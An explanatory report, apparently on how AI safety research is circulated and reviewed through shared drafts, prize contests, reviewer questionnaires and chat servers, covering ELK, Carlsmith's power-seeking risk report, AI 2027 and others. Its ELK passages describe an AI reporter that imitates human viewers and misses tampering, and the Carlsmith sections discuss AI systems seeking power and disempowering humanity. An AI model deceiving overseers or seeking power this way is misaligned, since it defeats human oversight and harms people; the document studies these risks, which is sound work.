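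In one round, the builder suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage. The operator knows about the tampering even if the viewers don't, so a reporter that copies the viewers no longer earns a perfect score. The breaker replies that a reporter could imitate a viewer who checks for every trick a human might think of. That reporter would pass the training and still miss a trick based on physics no human understands.

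The builder then proposes AI assistants that help people learn the missing science. The breaker answers that ordinary machine learning may pick up such knowledge far more efficiently than any process of explaining it to humans, so nobody could provide enough assistance. Next the builder suggests searching directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. The breaker objects that the best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to say where the diamond is. Matching an AI's concepts to human ones in this situation became the main focus of the Center's research. The report expresses the hope that by the end of 2022 its authors would be well on the way to a solution, or at least have a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

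The report would have been awkward to publish in a journal because it contains no experiments and its authors deliberately leave many details vague unless a counterexample depends on them. In a long online document, they could link each step to an appendix and reply to each likely objection. Academic work on the problem cites the report by author and year like any other paper, but describes the discussion as informal.

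### A contest run through shared documents

The Alignment Research Center soon invited outsiders to submit proposals through Google Docs. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants copied a template, wrote their proposal in it and shared it with the Center, with comment access so that staff could ask questions. Any proposal that survived all the counterexamples published so far would earn at least $5,000. A proposal would earn $50,000 if the Center had not already considered it and it either seemed promising enough or could be countered only with a new idea. The Center also gave $11,000 to four people for ideas they had proposed before the contest.

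The entries were private documents, but the Center added to the requirements publicly. When several people sent in similar ideas, the Center might describe the idea and a counterexample in the comments under the rules, and every later entry had to address that counterexample. A newcomer could therefore learn why an approach failed without knowing anyone at the Center.

The first round covered proposals submitted before January 14, 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Its *ELK prize results* gives final counts of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A little over a quarter of the proposals won a prize or an honorable mention, and the average prize, excluding honorable mentions, was about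 $7,800.

One of the winners, Sam Marks, wanted to penalize reporters for changing their answers abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. In a series of attempts, the thief raises the screen faster and faster, until it goes up between two frames and leaves no trace in the footage. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, since the diamond is gone both times, while a human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". The Center's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change inside the predictor but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answers abruptly too.

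Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the Center, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it was surprised by how similar they were. The Center may have considered most of the possible approaches before it published. The entrants may also have reached the same ideas because they had all read the same long document, which describes a series of approaches in the Center's own terms. The results don't show which explanation is right.

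Two of the prizewinners, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky, had a head start, as the report thanks them for discussions and comments. The Center encouraged authors to post their own submissions but did not post them all itself. Instead, it described the main families of ideas, which covered about 90% of the entries. Readers can learn what the rest contained only from their authors.

### Davidson's two forecasts

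Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, released his first report on AI timelines more conventionally. The full text of *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) appeared on the funder's website on March 25, 2021, six months after Cotra's draft. A post on the EA Forum, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, reproduced the introduction and invited comments. A Google Doc containing part of the text has the report's title followed by "external/public draft 1", so outside readers may well have seen the report in that form at some point.

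Davidson's approach ignores how AI works. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, it treats the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, as a series of trials that might each succeed. Every failure lowers the estimated chance for the next trial. Suppose each year counts as one trial and the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. One standard update rule, a generalization of Laplace's rule of succession, gives a chance of 1 in (300 + n) after n failures. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Counting trials by researchers' working years or by computing power gives different answers. Davidson settled on about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with other reasonable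 inputs giving 1% to 18%.

Davidson's report on takeoff speeds is much closer to Cotra's in both method and release. He announced it on LessWrong in January 2023 as a "draft report", in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* describes an event that March where he was still presenting a "draft paper". In June the funder's website published a version without the draft label, Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It gives a summary and links to three further parts and a folder of extra material. The first of those parts, the *Takeoff speeds report*, is a Google Doc.

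Davidson estimated how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to being able to automate all of them. Davidson guessed that automating all of them would take 10,000 times as much effective computing power, a measure that includes the quality of algorithms, as automating 20%. If effective computing power grows about threefold a year, that increase takes about eight years. Modeling investment and its bottlenecks more carefully lengthens the estimate to about 12 years, and accounting for AI doing some of the research shortens it to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, the median was about three years.

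Davidson's 2023 report, the next major forecast after Cotra's, gave a median date for AGI of 2043, ten years earlier than her model did. But it used her distribution for the computation needed to train AGI, though she had warned in 2020 that her quantitative estimates were unsettled. Davidson's results depended heavily on this distribution. With a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, he gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year. He wrote that the chance would be about 40% with a median of 10³¹.

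A forum commenter suspected that funders were making a similar mistake by treating Cotra's weights on the anchors as a justified default, when they were closer to an arbitrary choice that needed updating. Readers could at least test the inputs to Davidson's model, which Epoch had programmed. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone could enter other values and watch the forecast change. This is a more useful way to publish uncertain numbers than putting a warning at the top of a document, because a reader who distrusts an input can immediately see whether it matters.

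### What "draft" meant

The word "draft" meant different things in different cases. Cotra used it to warn readers that the numbers might be wrong and that her employer had not endorsed them. The Alignment Research Center never called its report a draft, and used a Google Doc simply to publish it. Davidson's draft was nearly finished. An engineer on the project later recalled that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking that the results held up. The central forecasts he announced in January 2023, such as an even chance of a takeoff shorter than three years, were the same in June.

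The draft label doesn't seem to have made any of these reports less influential, but it did make them harder to argue with. A critic may hear that the numbers were provisional or never officially adopted, even while other people keep using them. The author can also change a shared file after a critic has quoted it. Journals deal with this by giving each article a fixed, dated text and publishing corrections separately.

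Waiting for a final version has drawbacks too. If Cotra had held her report back until she was satisfied with every estimate, the public argument about it would have started later, or perhaps never. Davidson's extra year of checking produced a sturdier model, but for most of that year outsiders couldn't read a forecast that moved the predicted arrival of AGI ten years earlier. When people need work that is still uncertain, sharing an early draft with an honest warning is probably better than publishing nothing. Ideally, the author would return after a year or two and mark it as finished, replaced or abandoned.

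Recent reports seem more likely to appear as ordinary web pages. Davidson has since moved to Forethought, a research institute, and Forethought's *Tom Davidson* lists his 2026 work as dated articles on its own site, including one from September on whether a data shortage could prevent an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025 whose authors collected feedback on earlier drafts, also came out on its own website. These few cases don't show that anyone has stopped using Google Docs before publication. Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center already had websites when they released their reports as Google Docs, so the lack of one can't explain that choice.

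The older files are still in their original locations. Coefficient Giving has added a note to the web summary of Davidson's takeoff report, warning that the summary was published before the organization changed its name and that some of the content may be out of date. Readers who want the full argument still have to follow the summary's links to Google Docs.

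## How does draft circulation work as peer review, and how good is it?

Most draft circulation leaves too little record for anyone to judge how good the criticism was. The best exception is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report that estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI. Open Philanthropy, where Joe Carlsmith worked, then asked outsiders to review the estimate and published nearly all of their reviews.

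### The argument and its early readers

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power would do for those plans. He broke the case for worry into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

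1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
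6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith called this number highly unstable. His own low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 0.1% to 40%.

Carlsmith names all 22 people who commented on early versions, and a few footnotes each credit a commenter with a particular point, but readers can't tell what else the commenters objected to. At least four of them (Christiano, Cotra, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky) also wrote or commented on the Alignment Research Center's report later that year. Carlsmith warned that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

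In April 2021 Carlsmith made the draft public as a Google Doc and announced it on the EA Forum (Carlsmith 2021, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*). Two days later Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that a 5% chance of disaster implies 95% confidence that there won't be one. He also recalled his 2017 estimate that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations put the chance of a catastrophe from unsolved safety problems above 10%. Rohin Shah, one of the 22 early readers, doubted this and offered to bet on it. A survey followed, which is rare after a referee report, and its results came about a month later. According to another commenter's summary, safety researchers put the risk at about 30%, while Carlsmith and several older public estimates were around 3%.

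### The questionnaire

That summer, Open Philanthropy sent reviewers the report and a 20-question form. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), the form completed by Leopold Aschenbrenner, includes the full instructions. Reviewers emailed their answers to a colleague of Carlsmith's, who would by default pass them on to him so that he could improve the next version. They could send the colleague anything confidential separately. Anyone who wanted to comment in the margins first made their own copy of the draft, so reviewers didn't see each other's remarks as they would in an ordinary shared document.

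The review form followed the order of the report. For each premise, Open Philanthropy summarized Carlsmith's argument, asked whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and requested a rough probability. It preferred even rough numbers to words like "plausible" or "significant risk", and explained probabilities as choices between bets. For example, someone who would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if Kanye West becomes the next president thinks his chance is below 10%. At the end, Open Philanthropy asked separately whether it could publish the answers and the reviewer's name.

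Carlsmith wrote his replies directly into the review. Aschenbrenner's main objection was that rival powers would keep a misaligned AI in check, as they now do with China or Amazon. Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees are at humanity's mercy even though humans compete with one another and no single human has taken over the world. He said competition among AI systems would protect people only if people, with the tools they control, could still compete too. Aschenbrenner suggested using the US Navy to cut off a rogue system's supply of chips, or missiles to destroy its data centers. Carlsmith answered that running a trained system takes much less computing power than training it, and that governments might not be sure enough of the danger to act.

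The exchange makes their disagreement fairly clear. Aschenbrenner thought people could hold their own by using narrower AI tools and setting AI systems against each other, while Carlsmith expected this to work only for a while. The exchange stops after one round, so readers don't learn whether Aschenbrenner found the replies convincing.

### Twelve sets of answers

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains ten reviews posted in December 2021 and two more added in 2022 and 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format. The table gives the answers in percent, from highest to lowest overall risk.

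| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | >77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
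| *Carlsmith* | *65* | *80* | *40* | *65* | *40* | *95* | *5* |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99 (unclear) | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
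| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest overall figure is almost four million times the lowest. The median of the twelve is 2.75%, so the typical reviewer thought the risk somewhat lower than Carlsmith did.

Because everyone answered the same questions, readers can see where the reviewers disagreed. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but was almost sure they would do great damage if they were built and proved hard to align. With Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise, Wallace's answers would give about 11%. The engineer was confident that the systems were coming but gave only a 10% chance of trillion-dollar failures. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith about the first and last premises. His total is tiny mostly because his figures for the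 third and fifth premises are 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The two figures should be equal, because Open Philanthropy's form asked for the overall chance of scenarios in which all six premises hold. The published summary of his review mentions a worry that splitting an argument into many stages biases the answer. He seems to have judged the total directly and trusted that judgment more than the product. Given his 77% for the first premise, he would have needed to average about 97% on the other five for the product to reach 65%.

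### The trouble with multiplying many stages

Carlsmith had listed this objection himself. To see how the bias can arise, suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail, and the institutions running them are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing if the institutions are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent. Any one safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying 50% by itself three times gives 12.5%. But the real chance that all three fail is 36.5%, because the first failure is strong evidence that the institutions are incompetent. The correct figures to multiply are 50%, 82% and 89%. A reviewer who doesn't raise the later probabilities far enough will underestimate the risk. This matters especially for someone like Soares, who expected civilization to respond incompetently at every stage.

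Reviewers may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who gives 90% to each of six premises ends up at 53% overall, and a seventh would lower it further. The catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false, for example if somebody deployed a dangerous system by accident.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. They again multiply to about 5%, but he already knew the answer from the longer version and admitted that he had become used to thinking in its terms. Lifland worried instead that listing what must go wrong leads people to lower estimates of the risk than asking what must go right for humanity to be safe.

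Christiano defended the method in the public comment thread. He argued that very specific events mostly don't happen, and that if the only reason to expect one is an argument that needs several things to be true, people have to ask how likely each of them is. He conceded that the method fails when several steps share a common cause. Gregory Lewis added that good forecasters often break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, though he thought the longest chain he had used had four steps.

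The objection is a good reason not to treat the product as the final answer, but a weaker reason to stop asking about the stages. If Wallace and the engineer had each given only an overall number, they would have seemed to agree.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid for a larger review by people neither it nor Carlsmith had individually chosen. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that works with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In 2023, twenty-one of them completed almost the same questionnaire, with an extra question about the multiple-stage objection. The contract comes to $11,000 per forecaster, though it also covered forecasts on several other questions.

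Their median answers to the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, and their median for the overall risk was 1%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Multiplying the first three medians gives a 42% chance that the systems become possible, attractive to build and hard to align, twice his 21%. But the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his figure. They expected society to contain the problem. (All six medians together give 0.2%, less than the stated 1%, but the medians of separate answers don't have to multiply to the median of the totals.)

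The same forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives about 2.4%, without using the six stages. That is higher than 1%, as we would expect if the multiple-stage objection were right, but it also covers 130 more years.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. He hadn't found the forecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. These are reasonable grounds, but an author could use them to ignore almost any outside panel.

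### How this compares with a journal

A journal editor who picks referees usually has no stake in the paper. Open Philanthropy, which picked Carlsmith's first reviewers, was both his employer and a major funder of the field. It had good reason to want honest criticism, because it could use the report's findings to decide what to fund. A reviewer who hoped for a future grant had some reason to be polite, but the panel doesn't seem to have been very deferential, since one reviewer's estimate was 0.00002%.

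Journals usually hide referees' names from the author. Open Philanthropy preferred to publish them to give readers context, and ten of the twelve reviewers agreed to be named. The two anonymous reviewers both thought the risk was lower than Carlsmith did, but two people are too few to show that skeptics felt less free to speak openly, and the economist's view isn't public.

The biggest difference is that no reviewer could stop the report or make Carlsmith change it. It was public before Open Philanthropy collected the reviews, and the alignment journal that some researchers have since planned didn't exist yet. The version he put on arXiv in 2022, also without referees, has the same six premises and the same probabilities. It still leaves out the reasoning behind his timeline forecast, although Nanda had asked for more on timelines. In May 2022 Carlsmith also added a note saying that his overall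 estimate had risen above 10%. Seven of the ten reviewers at that point had given figures below 5%, so he had moved away from most of them. He may well have been right, but an editor would probably have asked him to explain the change in the text.

Carlsmith's reviews are a much better public record than most journals' reviews, because journals usually keep referee reports confidential, while here anyone can read the objections and check what became of them. For example, Carlsmith told Bensinger in the comment thread that he might move the wide range around his 5% from a footnote into the main text, but the 2022 version still has it in a footnote. One gap in the record is the anonymous computer scientist's answer on timelines, which the table notes might mean more than 99% or more than 0.99%. Nobody has resolved which.

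### Do chosen reviewers think alike?

A common criticism of informal peer review is that authors choose reviewers who share their assumptions. The pool of reviewers can also be skewed without anyone intending it. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Max Daniel pointed out that people who think an AI catastrophe is likely are more inclined to go into AI safety, so the field's average opinion may overstate the danger. He added that the bias could run the other way if the people who joined early were better at noticing warning signs.

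This panel was more varied than the charge suggests. Only two of its ten named members, Garfinkel and Soares, were among the 22 early readers, and four were academic philosophers (Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace). The median estimate from those four and the two anonymous reviewers is 2%. The median of the other six is almost 20%, though Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, both gave estimates below 1%. These groups are small and the division is rough, but the choice of reviewers could have decided the verdict. A panel drawn only from people like Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland would have told Carlsmith that his 5% was far too low, while the philosophers and superforecasters mostly thought it too high.

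The reviewers may also have agreed with Carlsmith too readily because they had read his numbers before giving their own. Four of the eleven who answered the question about incentives gave exactly his 80%. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figure for three of the six premises, in one case writing only that it seemed right. Only Soares largely replaced the six premises with his own. An easy improvement would be to ask reviewers for their probabilities before showing them the author's.

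Most of the premises are about events that haven't happened, so nobody can yet say which reviewers were right. The first premise is a partial exception, because AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that Wallace's 10% and Aschenbrenner's 25% for 2070 now look much too low. Those answers considerably lowered their overall estimates.

### AI 2027 and the part that few people checked

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers later put their own draft through a much larger private review. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Before releasing it in April 2025, they collected feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on technical work. They also ran tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. According to one of the authors, Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of short timelines,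 read the draft and liked it. Someone close to the project called this the most intense review of any big writing project they had seen, with comments in Google Docs over dozens of revisions.

Two months after the release, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, found serious problems in the forecast that accompanied the story. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examines how the forecast projected the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In one version of the model, which received about 40% of the weight, this length first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years wherever it starts. An AI that starts with tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach any target within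 45 months, as would one that starts at 15 minutes.

More than 100 readers missed this. One of the authors later explained that they sent the timelines model to everyone who received the later drafts, but almost nobody seems to have read it. They also asked a few forecasters to review the model, mainly to estimate its inputs, and one of them became a coauthor. Nobody raised titotal's objections. A long list of readers is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked a particular part of a document, and authors could help by saying who read which part.

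titotal showed the critique to Lifland before publishing it, and Lifland agreed with some of the points and promised several changes. His revised model put the arrival of superhuman AI coders a year or two later, according to *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, a response on LessWrong that defended much of the original. In that sense draft circulation worked in both directions, although the correction came after almost a million people had visited the scenario's website.

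The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode vindicated his view that arguments about AI doom need traditional peer review. The LessWrong response called this absurd, because a peer had reviewed the forecast in public and its authors were fixing the mistakes. But titotal, the physicist who reviewed it, reported planning to ignore the scenario and examining it only because it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. A forecast that influences a few funders but never becomes famous might not get such a careful reading.

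A climate researcher suggested on LessWrong that scenarios like *AI 2027* should be published with commentary from outside experts, including skeptics, so that readers can see the main disagreements from the start. An *AI 2027* author liked the idea and said the team might try a version of it. Open Philanthropy had already published similar commentary on Carlsmith's report, but only about eight months after the draft became public.

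## How do invitation-only Slack, Discord and forum spaces work?

Slack and Discord show messages in the order people send them, sorted only by channel and, if members use them, reply threads, whereas a comment in a Google Doc sits beside the sentence it criticizes. When people type at the same time, their questions and answers easily become interleaved. In a Discord conversation on September 5, 2021, the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky a new question at 11:32, between the two parts of Yudkowsky's reply to the previous question, which he posted at 11:27 and 11:33. Anyone who reads such a conversation later has to work out which answer belongs to which question.

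An author usually shares documents one at a time, whereas the managers of a workspace admit a person once. The new member can then read whatever people post in the open channels until they leave or a manager removes them. They can usually also read messages from before they joined, so someone who posts a candid remark doesn't know who will read it later.

On free Slack workspaces, members can view and search only the last 90 days of messages, according to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*. Older messages stay hidden unless the workspace upgrades to a paid plan. In August 2024, Slack also began deleting messages more than a year old from free workspaces, and nobody can restore them, according to its *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*. If a researcher posts an objection to a colleague's method on January 10, nobody can find it by mid-April. Upgrading before the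 following January would make it visible again, but after that it may be permanently lost unless someone has saved a copy.

In 2022, members of one Slack group debated moving to Discord. The group was for people who hoped to work in AI safety and wanted others to hold them to their plans. One person urged the move because Slack hid messages after three months unless the group paid $8.75 per user per month. The organizer preferred Slack's formatting and reply threads, and offered to cover the cost if necessary. The members voted 14 to 6 for Slack. Paying for those 20 voters would have cost $2,100 a year, and a workspace with 1,000 paid users would cost $105,000 a year, before any nonprofit discount. If nobody ever paid, the group's 2022 messages have probably disappeared. The organizer later judged the group mostly unsuccessful, for reasons unrelated to Slack's message limit.

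AI companies can afford to keep everything, which is one reason their internal chats can end up in court.

### Ways in

Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains AISafety.com with the help of volunteers, has the fullest public list of these spaces. Its directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, also covers online groups. It describes about a hundred groups and labels only a few of them invite-only. The table also includes the Constellation research center's workspace, which is not in the directory.

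| Who can join | Example | How they get in |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | EleutherAI's Discord | Join the server |
| Anyone with the link | AI Alignment Slack | Press a join button on AISafety.com |
| People on a course | BlueDot Impact's Slack | Take or teach one of its AI safety courses and receive an invitation |
| People the managers approve | Alignment Ecosystem Slack | Email the manager and make a case |
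| People who belong to an organization or office | Constellation's Slack | Work there |

The first two rows differ little in practice. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* calls the AI Alignment Slack the largest real-time community in the field, with thousands of members. A newcomer who finds the site can join within minutes. The Alignment Ecosystem Slack, for people who build up the field, is much harder to join, and the directory lists it as inactive.

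Some managers have considered stricter admission requirements. One LessWrong user was preparing a channel for people who fund alignment work and planned to admit only those who could verify that they had directed at least $10,000 to such work.

Public lists leave out some spaces on purpose. When LessWrong users tried to compile one, a contributor said they had heard of research groups with their own Slack and Discord workspaces, but kept the description vague because they didn't know how public the groups' existence was. The same person mentioned an invitation-only Google Group on technical AI safety, run by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, but couldn't find any public instructions for joining. Such lists therefore help people find groups that are looking for members, but give little indication of how much discussion takes place elsewhere.

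### A forum that everyone can read

A forum can also be open to readers but closed to most writers. MIRI tried this in March 2015 with the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (agentfoundations.org), a site for mathematical alignment research. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) mentions that a small group had already been using it privately for several months. Many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory, according to *Welcome, new contributors!*, and MIRI wanted the site to stay focused while letting new contributors find and join it directly.

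LessWrong already existed, but it covered too many other subjects. *New forum for MIRI research* explains that academics who were sent there wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory.

At first, outsiders could submit only links to work they had posted elsewhere. Members could reply to a link once one of them had liked it, and the public could see it once two had. People who submitted good work of their own, as judged by members' votes, would eventually receive permission to post directly.

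The LessWrong team built the Alignment Forum to replace this site. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (July 2018) says the old site was difficult to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. It adds that the site was devoted to a single approach, and that the team thought researchers with different approaches needed to talk to one another. When the Alignment Forum officially launched that October, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) listed helping new people start technical research as one of the forum's core goals.

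That goal is hard to combine with a rule that stops new people from posting, so the team copied everything on the Alignment Forum to LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Members could promote a good comment or post from LessWrong to the Forum, where its author could then join the discussion of it. LessWrong marked members' comments and votes with an omega sign, which made rank very visible. One user replied to the beta announcement that this "sucks" and asked the team to at least avoid showing everyone else their lack of worth.

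The Forum had between 50 and 100 members at its launch, and *Welcome & FAQ!* gave the same range almost three years later. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, so most contributors were not members. To join, a candidate needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally wasn't enough.

In 2021 a researcher who had applied to the Alignment Forum three times without getting an answer asked why the bar was so high. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a Forum administrator replied that almost all the researchers consulted when the Forum was created had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, because the quality was so low. Members could also promote other people's work, which made them more like a journal's editors than its authors.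 The administrator admitted that the application form was misleading. The team didn't answer applications individually, but used them as background information when it next decided whom to invite.

The claim about what researchers wanted is the administrator's recollection, but some evidence supports the compromise with LessWrong. Before the launch, the team asked people invited to the beta whether the connection to LessWrong would make them contribute more or less. Of the 34 who responded, only one expected to contribute less, and the median answer was that it made no difference. However, researchers who disliked LessWrong may have ignored the survey.

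The administrator also argued against a queue in which outsiders' posts would wait for approval, because moderators would have too much work and authors could wait days for any response. That August the Forum introduced a queue anyway. Non-members now get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if their post is rejected. In the meantime the post appears on LessWrong, where it can get replies that moderators can use to judge it.

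### MIRI's Discord channels

The September 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky was the first in a series. MIRI had set up a Discord server to work through disagreements about AGI with researchers from other organizations, and Nate Soares moderated the early sessions. According to *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the participants included Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI dates the conversations from September 5 to November 27.

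Ngo and Soares also kept running summaries in Google Docs, and others commented on them. People who had missed a session could respond to a summary without reading hours of chat.

MIRI then published the channels almost in full. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the transcripts, and in *2021 MIRI Conversations* he credits Matthew Graves with helping with much of the formatting. They corrected typos and a handful of confusing sentences, moved some messages so that replies followed questions, and joined logs where a conversation had jumped between channels. The only substantive content they removed was the names of people who preferred not to be cited. They kept the timestamps and added the Google Docs summaries and comments, using colors to show where each passage came from.

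Yudkowsky had also talked with a group of invitees in a separate chat that September. The transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, was published more cautiously, with parts redacted and everyone but Yudkowsky labeled "Anonymous" by default. Readers can follow the arguments but can't tell which organizations the skeptics came from, or whether two objections came from the same person. Most participants in the main series were established researchers, and several had already published their views, so they probably risked less by being named than a junior researcher would.

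The transcripts were hard to read even after editing. Yudkowsky added a note to the first one explaining that he had come with points to make and Ngo with questions, so some of his replies looked evasive. He also asked people not to summarize any argument in it as his "main" one, because he chose his arguments to suit the person he was talking to. Published chats generally have this problem, because someone in a chat may skip whatever the other person already accepts instead of trying to anticipate many kinds of reader, as they would in a paper.

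To help readers, MIRI wrote short summaries and recorded audio versions of many of the transcripts. It finished posting the series in early 2022. According to *AI views and disagreements AMA*, it invited the public to question some of the researchers on LessWrong on March 2, which let outsiders join the argument almost six months after it had begun.

### Research in an open Discord

EleutherAI let outsiders in from the start. A group made up largely of software engineers and hobbyists founded it in July 2020 to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe running the organization entirely on a Discord server that anyone could join. Members could read every channel except a few used for administration and moderation. A member with an idea would run the first experiments alone, recruit volunteers from the server,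 and then ask for a share of the group's computing power. Larger projects got their own channels, where other members could follow the work or offer help.

The group produced several language models this way, including GPT-NeoX-20B, which was the largest model the public could download when it was released. It also ran alignment reading groups and published blog posts based on alignment discussions on the server.

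Phang and colleagues report that openness attracted researchers working on similar problems, who offered suggestions and stories from their own work. Newcomers could search old conversations to learn how a project had reached its current state. Some people with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors or led projects within weeks. The report also says members felt comfortable sharing negative results and half-supported guesses. The researchers who defended private drafts on LessWrong thought people would keep these out of public view. The report attributes members' comfort partly to Discord's association with gaming, which kept the tone light. Many early members also came from outside academia, so they may have worried less about their professional reputations.

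An open Discord is still harder to find than a public forum. Members can search its messages from inside the server, but the messages don't normally show up in Google. Many users of the Felicifia forum found it through Google.

Openness also caused problems. Volunteers lost interest and delivered work late or not at all, though this has more to do with being unpaid than with working in the open. Outsiders could take an idea from a channel and publish it first without giving credit. Members sometimes cited their own tweets to show that they had the idea earlier, which didn't always work, but the group decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the loss. The group could review the risks of a major model before releasing it, but it couldn't check every chat message for potentially harmful information, so it relied on members' judgment.

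The group wrote this account itself and had good reason to be proud of the project. It doesn't compare its output with that of a similar group working in private, but it notes that other well-known open research collaborations kept more of their discussion closed. BigScience worked in an invitation-only Slack. LAION had a public Discord server but did much of its research in a second, private one until the work was ready to show people.

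## Who gets access to private discussion, and who is left out?

Nobody seems to have surveyed alignment researchers about which private documents they can read, and authors don't publish lists of the people they left out. The direct evidence on access therefore comes from a few participants' accounts. Job advertisements, co-authorship records and office locations provide some indirect evidence.

### How authors choose their readers

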